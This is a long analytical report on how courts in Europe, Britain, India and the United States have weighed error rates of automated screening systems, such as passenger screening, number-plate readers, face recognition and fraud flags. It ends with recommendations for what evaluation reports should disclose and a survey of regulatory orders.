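The Court of Justice of the European Union had already dealt with errors in passenger screening in its *Opinion of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 26 July 2017* (2017), usually called Opinion 1/15, which stopped a draft agreement on sending passenger records to Canada. The court had no error rate to consider then. According to a summary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, it reasoned that automated analysis always has some margin of error, so a person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against a passenger.

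In 2022 the judges had the figure, and they set more detailed conditions. They let the directive stand but read it narrowly.

The first condition is that officials must check each match individually. *Ligue des droits humains* requires governments to give them clear, precise and objective criteria for doing so. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, adds that affected passengers must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court. Without these safeguards, a reviewer could approve a match on a hunch, and nobody could tell whether the review was catching errors or adding to them.

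The criteria that the software applies must also be reliable and must not discriminate. They must take account of circumstances that point away from suspicion as well as towards it, and officials must review them regularly. The court explicitly linked this to reducing false positives but did not say how low the rate should be. A government that did all this would arguably comply even if five out of six matches were wrong.

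The court also read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It was concerned that nobody might be able to work out why such a program had flagged a passenger. The reviewer then could not check the reasons, and the passenger could not challenge them in court.

The ban also helps with measurement, because an error rate from last year describes this year's software only if the software hasn't changed. However, fixed criteria go out of date as smugglers change their habits. The wording seems to leave room for criteria that machine learning helped to find, as long as people approve them and the program can't alter them afterwards.

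The court may have made repeated false matches more common. The directive lets officials keep a record of a rejected match, so that the software doesn't flag the same person again, but only for as long as they keep the underlying passenger data. The court cut that period from five years to six months for ordinary passengers. Someone who shares a name with a wanted man and flies once a year will presumably now be falsely matched every time.

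Governments also may not apply the passenger screening system to flights within the EU unless there is a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Screening fewer people reduces the number of false matches, but it doesn't necessarily make any one match more likely to be right.

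### Eight million number plates a month

Bavaria's police have used automatic number-plate readers since 2006, mostly on motorways. A camera photographs each passing vehicle from behind, software converts the picture to text, and a computer checks the text against lists of wanted plates. If it finds a match, an officer compares the photograph with the listed plate on a screen. The police first published detailed counts for June to September 2011. These counts appear in *Automatisierte Kennzeichenerfassung; Eingriff in das Grundrecht auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2014), a judgment of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court.

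| Per month | |
| --- | --- |
| Plates scanned | about 8 million |
| Alerts | 40,000 to 50,000 |
| Genuine hits | 500 to 600 |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 0.5% to 0.6% |
| Precision (calculated) | 1.0% to 1.5% |

The false positive rate comes from dividing between 39,400 and 49,500 false alerts by 8 million scans.

About 99% of the software's alerts were wrong, even though it correctly cleared more than 99% of the plates that weren't on a list. Only about one scan in 14,500 produced a genuine hit, so false alerts far outnumbered correct ones. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have had to fall by a factor of about 80.

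Most number-plate alerts in three German states were misreadings. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group that supported the legal challenge, gives the example of software reading the letter I as the number 1. It puts the share of false alerts at 98% in Bavaria, 93% in Hesse and 92% in Baden-Württemberg. With identical equipment, a state with more wanted plates on its roads would have a lower share of false alerts, so these figures don't show that Bavaria had the worst cameras.

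Other official and political documents use the same counts differently. A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, says that hits made up about 0.0075% of the plates scanned (600 out of 8 million). It also says that the scanning affected about 8 million people a month, but that figure counts scans, and a daily commuter could account for about 40 of them.

After the constitutional court's ruling, the Bavarian government defended the system in *Bayerns Innenminister Joachim Herrmann zur Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2019), which reports about 8.5 million vehicles scanned a month and about 10,000 police follow-ups a year. If each follow-up was a genuine hit and 98% of alerts were still false, officers had to reject about 490,000 alerts a year to find the 10,000 genuine ones.

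Even a genuine hit shows only that the software read a listed plate correctly. The driver may not be the person the police are looking for.

### Why a scan without a match still counts

The man who sued wanted the police to stop scanning his number plate, which was not on any list. He drove about 25,000 kilometres a year, often between his homes in Bavaria and Austria. To succeed, he first had to show that the scanning interfered with his right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to control one's personal data, and three courts each answered that question differently.

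| Court | Does a scan with no match interfere? | Does a false match interfere? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, 2012 | No | Yes |
| Federal Administrative Court, 2014 | No | No |
| Federal Constitutional Court, 2018 | Yes | Yes |

The Bavarian judges said false matches were relatively frequent, so it was likely enough that the claimant had experienced one or would in future. A rough calculation supports them. If he passed 500 cameras in a year and each scan had a 0.5% chance of a false match, he would have a 92% chance of at least one. Errors probably cluster on plates with confusing characters, so his own risk could have been much higher or lower. Oddly, under this approach, more accurate cameras would have left him with no interference to complain about. He lost anyway, because the judges thought the law authorising the scanning was constitutional.

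The federal administrative judges thought that an officer who looks at a false match only wants to correct the machine's mistake and has no interest in the driver. Because the officer also deletes the record at once, they found no interference with the driver's rights.

In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held, by five votes to two, that every scan interferes with the driver's rights, whatever the result. This departed from its 2008 ruling. The court had long held that there is no interference when a system picks up someone's data by accident and immediately deletes it. But number-plate readers scan innocent drivers deliberately, because the police want to check every vehicle to find the few they are looking for. Drivers can continue unhindered only if the police lists contain nothing relevant about them, and the judges thought that people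 in a free society shouldn't have to prove their integrity in this way. A speed camera is different, because it takes a picture only after someone has broken the limit.

Under the ruling, the error rate did not affect whether the driver could complain. It could still have affected whether the scanning was proportionate, but the court asked only whether the cameras made the police more likely to find what they were looking for. A system with 1% precision passes that test if it produces 500 hits a month.

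This is more defensible for number plates than for faces. An officer can see at a glance whether two plates have the same characters, and the driver never knows about the alert. Operators make many more mistakes when comparing faces, and those mistakes can lead to a street stop.

The court considered the interference more serious because the system scanned so many drivers who had given no cause for it, but less serious because the data were deleted within seconds. The British judges in Bridges, by contrast, refused to multiply a minor intrusion by the number of people affected.

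Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found parts of Bavaria's law on number-plate matching unconstitutional and gave the state until the end of 2019 to replace them. It held that the police could use the cameras only to protect interests of considerable weight, and only with lists relevant to the purpose of each operation. Limiting the lists should also reduce false matches, although the judges didn't give that as a reason. The police had to document why they used the cameras and which lists they chose, but the court didn't require them to record how many alerts were wrong.

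### SyRI: no figures at all

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government program that combined personal data from different agencies to predict who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind the program violated the right to private life.

Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government refused to give the court meaningful information about how SyRI produced its results, and that the judges weren't persuaded the government needed to hide the risk model. The state also disclosed no performance figures, so the court couldn't weigh the intrusion on everyone whose data went into the system against the fraud the system found. The secrecy worked against the state because it had to justify the interference, whereas in Loomis similar secrecy worked against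 the defendant, who couldn't show that his score was wrong.

As with COMPAS, the government could have disclosed SyRI's precision without revealing the model. A low figure might have hurt its case, but even a high one might not have been enough, because the judges also objected that people couldn't find out how the system had used their data, which an error rate wouldn't have shown.

According to the Dutch campaign group Privacy First, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government didn't appeal, so the judgment is final.

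## How judges handled the numbers, compared

| Case and system | Figure before the court | Divided by | Measured by | What the judges did with it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges, live face matching | 72% false | alerts | a police constable | found it couldn't settle the question of bias | police lost on three of five grounds |
| Thompson and Carlo, live face matching | 1 in 6,000; 1 in 33,435; 2.1% | test passes; faces; alerts | national laboratory; police | recorded it, as nobody disputed it | claim dismissed |
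| Sadhan Haldar, missing children | 2,930 matches; "accuracy" of 2%, then under 1% | unclear | not explained | heard the results of a trial it had ordered | police kept the software |
| Jantar Mantar, protesters | 2,873 matches | nothing | police | treated the list as a starting point for inquiries | one new criminal case allowed |
| Aadhaar, fingerprints | 0.232% failures, among others | not stated | the agency running it | applied it to people and to authentications | scheme mostly upheld |
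| Telangana, ration cards | none | – | – | objected to cancelling before checking | state had to re-check the cards |
| West Bengal, voter rolls | 91% of names restored | appeals decided | appeal tribunals | asked for more data | pending |
| Loomis, risk score | about 0.70 | pairs of offenders | researchers in other states | declined to assess the science | sentence upheld, warnings required |
| Ewert, risk scores | none | – | – | held the lack of research unlawful | declaration |
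| Arteaga and Miles, face search | none for the search | – | – | ordered disclosure | prosecutors had to supply details |
| Lynch, face search | a rating of one star | – | – | required him to show that the missing photographs mattered | conviction upheld |
| Johnson, face search | none | – | – | treated the search as the source of the case | conviction reversed |
| Hardy, gunshot detector | none for telling guns apart | – | – | required a hearing on reliability | one count reversed |
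| Gissantaner, DNA software | about 1% falsely included | non-contributors tested | outside researchers | accepted it | evidence admitted |
| Anderson, DNA software | 0.005% | non-contributors tested | the developer and a state laboratory | accepted it | evidence admitted |
| Bauserman, fraud flags | 93% wrong | automated findings reviewed | the agency itself | didn't need it | claimants could sue |
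| UnitedHealth, care predictions | 90% wrong | denials appealed | alleged by patients | assumed the allegations were true for now | two of seven claims go ahead |
| Ligue des droits humains, air passengers | at least five in six wrong | matches | national reviewers | accepted that it limited usefulness | directive upheld but narrowed |
| Bavaria, number plates | about 99% wrong | alerts | police | decided on other grounds | parts of the law struck down |
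| SyRI, fraud prediction | none | – | – | held the secrecy against the state | law struck down |

The second row may change on appeal. On the day of the ruling, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported plans for an appeal.

### Alerts or scans

People who run a system tend to report its errors as a share of all scans, while people who oppose it tend to report them as a share of alerts. In Bavaria, the same errors were about 99% of alerts and about 0.5% of scans. London's police commissioner used the share of scans when he announced his court victory, while the group supporting the Bavarian driver used the share of alerts.

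The choice of total depends on the speaker mainly when the speaker is free to choose it. South Wales Police gave the court its unflattering 72% because the force hadn't counted the faces and had no other rate to offer. The European Commission published the five in six itself, but in a review that the directive required. London's police also publish their false alerts as a share of all alerts, but that share is now only 0.5%.

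Judges in London and Bavaria had the counts for both rates, and neither rate decided either case.

### Who notices a missing total

In Bridges, the Court of Appeal refused to draw a conclusion about bias from alerts alone, while the Aadhaar majority accepted a percentage without a stated total. This contrast probably had more to do with the lawyers than with any difference in the judges' skill with numbers. In Bridges, an expert explained what the alert data left out, whereas the Aadhaar petitioners had themselves adopted the agency's 0.232% figure.

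In the lower court, Haddon-Cave and Swift had the same expert's evidence but still found for the police, because they thought the force had no duty to look for bias without a specific reason. The gap in the data became important only when the Court of Appeal took a different view of the law.

### Small rates and large populations

The argument that a small error rate affects many people in a large population persuaded Justice Chandrachud, who dissented in the Aadhaar case. It did not persuade his colleagues, although they had heard that 0.232% meant 2.76 million people. Germany's constitutional court also gave weight to the number of people scanned, but British courts have not. Holgate and Farbey summarise the rule from Bridges as a matter of "judgment not multiplication".

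The rule against multiplying harm by the number of people affected is partly sensible. If twice as many people pass a camera, arrests and false alerts both roughly double, so the balance between them stays the same. But a court that applies this rule to the harm should also apply it to the benefit, and the judges in Bridges did not.

Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. A senior officer deciding whether to send a van to Croydon therefore has to consider how many people it would affect, but a judge reviewing the decision may ignore that number.

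### Who must prove what

Error rates explain few of the outcomes. Judges upheld the EU's passenger screening even though five in six matches were wrong, and struck down the Dutch fraud law without any figure for its error rate.

Ewert is the best evidence that the legal route matters more, because the same judges reached different results on the same record. Ewert won where he only had to show a failure to inquire and lost where he had to prove something about the errors themselves. Bridges also won on a duty to inquire and lost on proportionality.

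A party can also frame a case so that accuracy hardly matters. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of Thompson and Carlo left significant questions unanswered.

Two things count against this explanation. First, in four cases the side relying on the system offered an error rate of about 1% or less (Thompson and Carlo, Aadhaar, Gissantaner and Anderson) and won all four. This is probably partly selection, since opponents faced with a good figure tend to argue about something else, but a low error rate surely helps. Second, the prosecution in the DNA cases had to show that the software was reliable, but the judges left gaps in the testing for the defence to raise in cross-examination, so the burden of proof mattered less than it would have if strictly enforced.

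### "A person checks every match"

This is the commonest defence of these systems, and there is now a fair amount of research on it.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine of the pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of these pairs at the loosest security setting and 21% at the strictest, because a strict algorithm's remaining mistakes are people who look alike. This false acceptance rate also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. Volunteers correctly matched the three same-person pairs only 67% of the time.

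A check like that is useful. In the worked example at the start of this report, a camera produced 18 correct alerts and 20 false ones. Checkers who performed like these volunteers at the strictest setting would leave about 12 correct alerts and four false ones. That would raise precision from 47% to about 74%, but the checkers would also reject six correct alerts. The result doesn't support loose thresholds, because the strictest setting produced about 100 times fewer false matches than the loosest, and about 40 times fewer would get through even though the volunteers checked less accurately at that setting.

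Checking matches may be harder for police than it was for the volunteers, who had good photographs. The strictest setting in the study allowed between one false match in 100,000 comparisons and one in a million. London's cameras produce about one in four billion, if the figure of one false alert per 250,000 faces is right and the watchlist holds about 15,500 people. Edakoth and colleagues expect checkers to do worse as settings get stricter.

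The volunteers also didn't know what the algorithm had decided, whereas a police operator sees only pairs that the software has matched. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, then saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by always copying the system. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long people had seen the faces.

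People also adjust to what they are told about a system's accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people advice from the same software but described the software as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Their statistical model implies that a typical participant spotted about 73% of the software's mistakes after hearing "95%" and about 79% after hearing "70%". A force that tells its operators the system rarely errs may therefore make them slightly worse at catching its errors.

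Hiding the software's advice until someone asks for it doesn't seem to help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people asked for the advice on about a quarter of the face pairs and did no better overall. The paper also cites earlier work in which statistically combining the separate judgements of one trained examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy. That suggests the checker should reach a view before seeing the software's, but an alert shows the software's view first.

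Searches that return several candidates are riskier. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect's picture with three lookalikes, all presumably innocent. In one search 74% picked someone, and in the other 57%. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. However, people most often picked the man randomly assigned a history of similar crimes. In Delhi, everyone on the police list has a record, and the officers verifying the list know it.

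All these participants were amateurs. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that professional groups had error rates below 10% on a hard test where students had error rates above 30%. But the passport officers in the study that New Jersey's public defenders submitted did no better than students, so the defence depends on the checker's training.

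In London, only four of the 12 false alerts between January and October 2025 led to no contact with the person, so officers looking at the pictures stopped at most a third of this small number of errors. This is partly because the policy generally expects officers to approach the person and says an alert alone isn't enough for an arrest. The conversation then becomes the main check, and its burden falls on the person wrongly flagged, as it did on Shaun Thompson.

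Several courts have accepted the defence in some form:

- Haddon-Cave and Swift called the operator's check a failsafe.
- Germany's federal administrative judges thought an officer's glance at a misread plate did the driver no harm.
- The EU's Court of Justice accepted human review but insisted on clear criteria for it.
- India's Supreme Court let a criminal case proceed on a list that officers had yet to verify.

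The Court of Appeal in Bridges held that having people check the matches did not resolve the complaint about bias, and appeal judges in New Jersey and Maryland weren't satisfied that later identifications made the original search irrelevant. None of these rulings seems to rely on a measurement of how often checkers let wrong matches through.

### What judges and jurors make of error rates

*Reasoning about Forensic Science Evidence* (Spellman and Quigley-McBride, 2023) concludes that lawyers and judges often don't understand forensic science and its limits well. In one experiment with made-up forensic reports, criminal judges and defence lawyers interpreted likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic professionals did much better.

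Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence*. They also describe research on base rates, including an experiment in which people guessed whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer and gave too little weight to how many of each there were. A judge who reads "one false alert in 6,000" and forgets how few passers-by are on the watchlist makes the same mistake.

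In *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, however, mock jurors' estimates of guilt broadly followed what the statistics implied, and both their estimates and their verdicts changed appropriately with the chance of a false report of a match. Their one error was giving DNA too much weight when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match. Anderson is similar, because a laboratory mix-up there would be far more likely than a coincidental match.

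These experiments are about evidence against one defendant, so they are less useful for understanding how judges handle a system that scans millions of people. The difficulty in those cases is usually that someone has left out a number, and better statistical training wouldn't supply it.

### Leaving it to regulators

Holgate and Farbey said their court wasn't concerned with the merits of live facial recognition, and that such choices belong to the public authorities to which Parliament or the common law has entrusted them. A stronger view is that courts should leave error rates entirely to regulators. A regulator can commission tests, compare forces and repeat the work every year, while judges see only what the parties bring them. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* (2026), a comment by public lawyers, notes that more than five years passed between Bridges and the London ruling. The software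 changed a great deal in that time.

But Holgate and Farbey were deferring to the police, who run the system, and regulators' record in these cases is mixed. Britain's data protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias in the national police database. The most misleading figure in the table, 0.232%, came from the statutory agency that runs Aadhaar.

The courts in Bridges and Ewert took a middle position. They held that a public body acts unlawfully if it doesn't try to find out its own error rate, but they didn't set an acceptable rate, which judges are badly placed to do. Regulators would have more information if more courts did the same.

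## What an evaluation report must state to be usable in court

An evaluation report is usable in court if a judge can calculate from it the rate that the legal question depends on. The tester usually can't know which rate that will be. The same face matcher might come up in a privacy claim, where the false positive rate matters, and in a robbery trial, where the jury needs the precision. The safest course is to publish the counts behind every percentage, so that anyone can calculate the rate they need.

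### Version, threshold and list

The report should give the exact software version, the threshold, and the dates when the operator used that version at that threshold. In Bridges, the 290 alerts came from two algorithms run at three or more thresholds. In Thompson and Carlo, the judges quoted results from a test at a threshold of 0.60, although the police were using 0.64.

The report should also state the size of the watchlist, since false alerts normally grow with it, and how many of its entries are wrong. Buenos Aires introduced face recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. The campaigners who sued the city said that 141 of the 1,648 people detained (8.6%) weren't wanted for anything, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023). But Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court* cites a Wired investigation that attributed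 arbitrary police checks or arrests to 140 errors in the database. If that's right, the software may have correctly matched many of those people to entries that shouldn't have been there, and a test of the software alone would have missed the problem.

### Both error rates and the precision

The report should give the false positive and false negative rates each as a count over a total, and name the unit, as in "12 false alerts in 4,000 passes". The Metropolitan Police's log has no column for people the system missed, and the judges in the Aadhaar case were not told what the 0.232% was a percentage of.

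Precision depends on the base rate, which the tester can't know for every place where someone might use the system. A report written before the first deployment should therefore give the precision at several base rates. This is what it would look like for software that catches 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 50,000 others:

| Listed people in the crowd | Share of alerts that would be correct |
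| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4% |

After some months of use, the operator can estimate the base rate from its own records. It divides the number of correct alerts by the share of listed people the software catches to estimate how many listed people walked past. With 45 correct alerts and a 90% catch rate, that is about 50 people. If the cameras scanned 500,000 faces in that time, the base rate was about 1 in 10,000.

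### Zero errors in 300 trials

People can easily read too much into a test that finds no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% still has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of making no errors in 300 independent trials.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% convention, 300 error-free trials rule out an error rate of 2% but only just rule out 1%. In general, the highest error rate p that n error-free trials leave open satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p is about 3 ÷ n for small p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A supplier who claims fewer than one error in 100,000 trials needs about 300,000 error-free trials to support the claim.

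The trials must also be independent, and repeated passes by one person aren't. In Mansfield's test of the London software, about 4,000 passes produced no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. Counting passes, the rule gives a limit of about 1 in 1,300. But the false alerts at lower thresholds clustered on a few faces, so it may be fairer to count the 405 recruits, which gives a limit of 1 in 135. The right answer lies somewhere between the two, and a report that gives only the number of passes hides the difference. (Both limits are for the test's list of 178,000 photographs, so they would be lower for the force's much shorter list.)

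When errors do occur, biometrics testers often use the rule of 30. Someone who has counted at least 30 independent errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The false-match finding in Thompson and Carlo came from seven people.

### Error rates by group

For each group, the report should give the number of people tested, the number of errors, and a confidence interval, which is the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. It should give results for each combination of sex and ethnicity, because nearly all of the Cognitec software's errors with Black people involved women.

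A report that states "no statistically significant difference" between groups should also give the confidence intervals, which the police evidence in Thompson and Carlo did not. If a test includes 100 people from each of two groups and finds no errors, either group could still have a true error rate of up to 3%. The result is consistent with equal error rates, but also with a rate 30 times as high for one group as for the other (3% against 0.1%).

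The report can also include results at a threshold lower than the one in use, where there are more errors to compare. These results don't measure the error rate in use, but they may show which group the rarer errors at the higher threshold are likely to affect.

### The street and the operator

The 2022 recruits were told not to look at their phones, and every filming day was sunny. A report should list such differences between the test and real use, and state whether each one probably raises or lowers the error rates.

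If a person checks the software's matches, the report should state the accuracy of that check separately, because operators let errors through too, as the mistaken stops at the Six Nations rugby games showed. Testers can measure it by planting pairs of known faces, some genuine matches and some lookalikes, among the alerts operators see. The lookalikes must be pairs the software has matched, because random strangers would be too easy to tell apart and would make the operators look more accurate than they are.

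If the software wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 passers-by and operators accept a fifth of those false alerts, officers will wrongly stop about 1 in 25,000. A report that gives only the last figure would become inaccurate if new operators accepted a different share of the false alerts.

### Who tested, and who paid

The report should name who ran the test, who paid for it and who chose the test material. In Anderson, the software company's founder had co-written most of the validation studies. A developer's own test can still be good, because nobody knows the software better. The reader mainly needs to know whether the developer could have left out the hard cases, so the report should also list every test run on this version, including those that went badly.

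### Logs without everyone's data

South Wales Police couldn't check its software for bias because the system had deleted the data on everyone it didn't match. An operator can keep what an auditor needs without keeping those faces. For each deployment, the log should contain:

- the software version, threshold and list size
- the number of faces scanned
- the number of faces at each similarity score
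- every alert, what the operator decided, and whether anyone later confirmed it, ruled it out or never found out

The third item is easy to provide but rarely mentioned. Because it contains only totals, it identifies nobody, and it would let an auditor calculate how many alerts the same crowd would have set off at any other threshold.

These totals don't show how many people the system missed or the make-up of the crowd. Measuring those still requires volunteers or sampled footage. For fraud flags and insurance denials, the equivalent is to have staff re-examine a random sample of a few hundred cases. The sample must include cases the software didn't flag and people who didn't appeal, whom the figures in the UnitedHealth case leave out.

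### What the rules now require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a report, but the relevant articles don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for police face matching and decisions about public benefits. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

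These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

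One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make group error rates easier to produce.

The articles will leave gaps even when they apply. Neither prescribes a metric, so a provider could declare both error rates and leave out precision. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and neither article entitles a defendant to see them. The Act's minimum log for remote face recognition covers the time of use, the database, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the match, but not the number of faces scanned. An operator could therefore meet that minimum and still be unable to calculate a false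 positive rate, as in Bridges.

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, is more exact. It distinguishes tests on stored images, tests with recruits in a staged setting, and tests in real use. Part 10, published in 2024, covers differences between demographic groups. The standard defines the error rates for searches in terms of list size and threshold. Each rate covers either people known to be on the list or people known not to be on it, so a tester could follow the standard without reporting precision. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

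National rules are patchier:

- In England and Wales, the Criminal Practice Directions tell judges to consider whether an expert's opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty in its methods. That helps only when an expert gives evidence. A separate transparency standard makes central government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools, but it doesn't bind police forces.
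- In the United States, Rule 702 lets a judge consider an error rate without fixing its form, and Rule 707 is still only a proposal. Washington State goes further. Its 2020 law on face recognition requires public agencies to report the rate of false matches and to explain how they will address independently determined error rates above 1%. But 1% of what? As a share of passers-by, it would allow 1,000 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. As a share of alerts, few live systems could meet it.
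- India doesn't seem to have any rule in force that requires an error rate. Its 2023 data protection Act contains a duty to keep personal data accurate when it feeds into decisions about people, but that is a duty about the records, and the government can exempt state bodies from the Act.

### Orders that dictated the reporting

American consumer protection agencies have set more detailed reporting rules than most courts have, because advertising law already requires companies to have evidence for their claims.

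Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the software made up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after finding that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024).

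The press release doesn't specify whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or something else. If they were sentences, and a summary has 20 of them, the claim allows a severe error in one summary in 5,000. By the rule of three, checking the claim would mean reviewing 300,000 items and finding no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work.

For five years, Pieces' settlement with the Texas Attorney General requires the company to define any metric it advertises and explain the calculation, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The company may instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. That alternative seems a mistake, because a customer could then get an audited number without learning what it measures. Pieces paid no money, but a breach of the settlement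 would be prima facie evidence of a consumer protection violation under Texas law, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces denies wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained similar orders, including one concerning Evolv, whose scanners look for weapons in over 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student, and that the school then raised the sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate. The FTC's summary doesn't define that rate, but it probably means that about half the people walking through set off the alarm. If it were the share of alerts that were wrong, it would be close to 100%, because so few pupils carry weapons.

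A federal court approved the Evolv order in December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection accuracy, false alarm rates or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also lets some schools cancel their contracts. In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about matters including its product and testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026).

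Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and that it was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. Read literally, the 53% figure covers only AI-generated text, so it implies a false negative rate of about 47%. It doesn't show how often the tool labeled human writing as AI-generated, which is the error that matters to a student accused of cheating.

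The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) contains the most useful list of records any of these agencies has produced. The company must keep its test data and document why it chose its metrics, how many examples of each kind the test included, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the test data suits the expected use. It must also document analyses such as confusion matrices, which are tables of true and false positives and negatives. Anyone with these records could calculate every rate discussed here.

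But the company only has to keep them. The FTC's published analysis also describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the company's website. That duty appears in neither the text of the proposed order nor the FTC's summary of the final one.

A third order concerns face recognition. IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, therefore requires the company to record both the number of images and the number of different people in them, and to keep any information that contradicts the results.

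Buenos Aires is the clearest example of a court requiring safeguards before a system could restart. In September 2022 Judge Elena Liberatori ruled that the city had introduced its system without duly protecting residents' rights. An appeal court upheld her decision in April 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it met certain requirements, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023), a summary by CELS, one of the groups that sued. Biometric Update lists an audit, a control mechanism and a privacy impact assessment among the requirements. The audit could include a study of whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

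The city and the campaigners then disagreed about how to audit the system. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that officials suggested switching it on and auditing it while it ran, but this failed because the ban applied until the controls existed. Beatriz Busaniche, who heads the digital rights group Vía Libre, said the big problem was "who does the audit and how".

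Both sides had a point. Nobody can measure a system's precision on real crowds while it's switched off, but a test with volunteers could have measured both error rates, overall and by group, without scanning the public. According to Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026), the system was still suspended in December 2025, while several Argentine provinces were adopting similar ones.

### Objections

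Very little of what an evaluation report must state would reveal trade secrets, which is usually suppliers' first objection to disclosure. Error counts, a version number and a list size don't reveal how the software works. When a defendant needs something confidential, a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. An expert can also test the software without seeing the code, as Anderson's lawyers had the chance to do. A public body can avoid much of the dispute by including in the purchase contract a right to test the software and publish the results.

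Cost is a better objection. Raposo, a law scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only bought time. A small police force can't recruit 400 volunteers and film them in two cities, but one laboratory test can serve every force that uses the same version and settings, as Mansfield's served London and South Wales. Each force would then only need to add its own list size, its counts and a check on its operators. Some requirements could also depend on what happens to a person after a match, since a tool that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need any of this testing or reporting.

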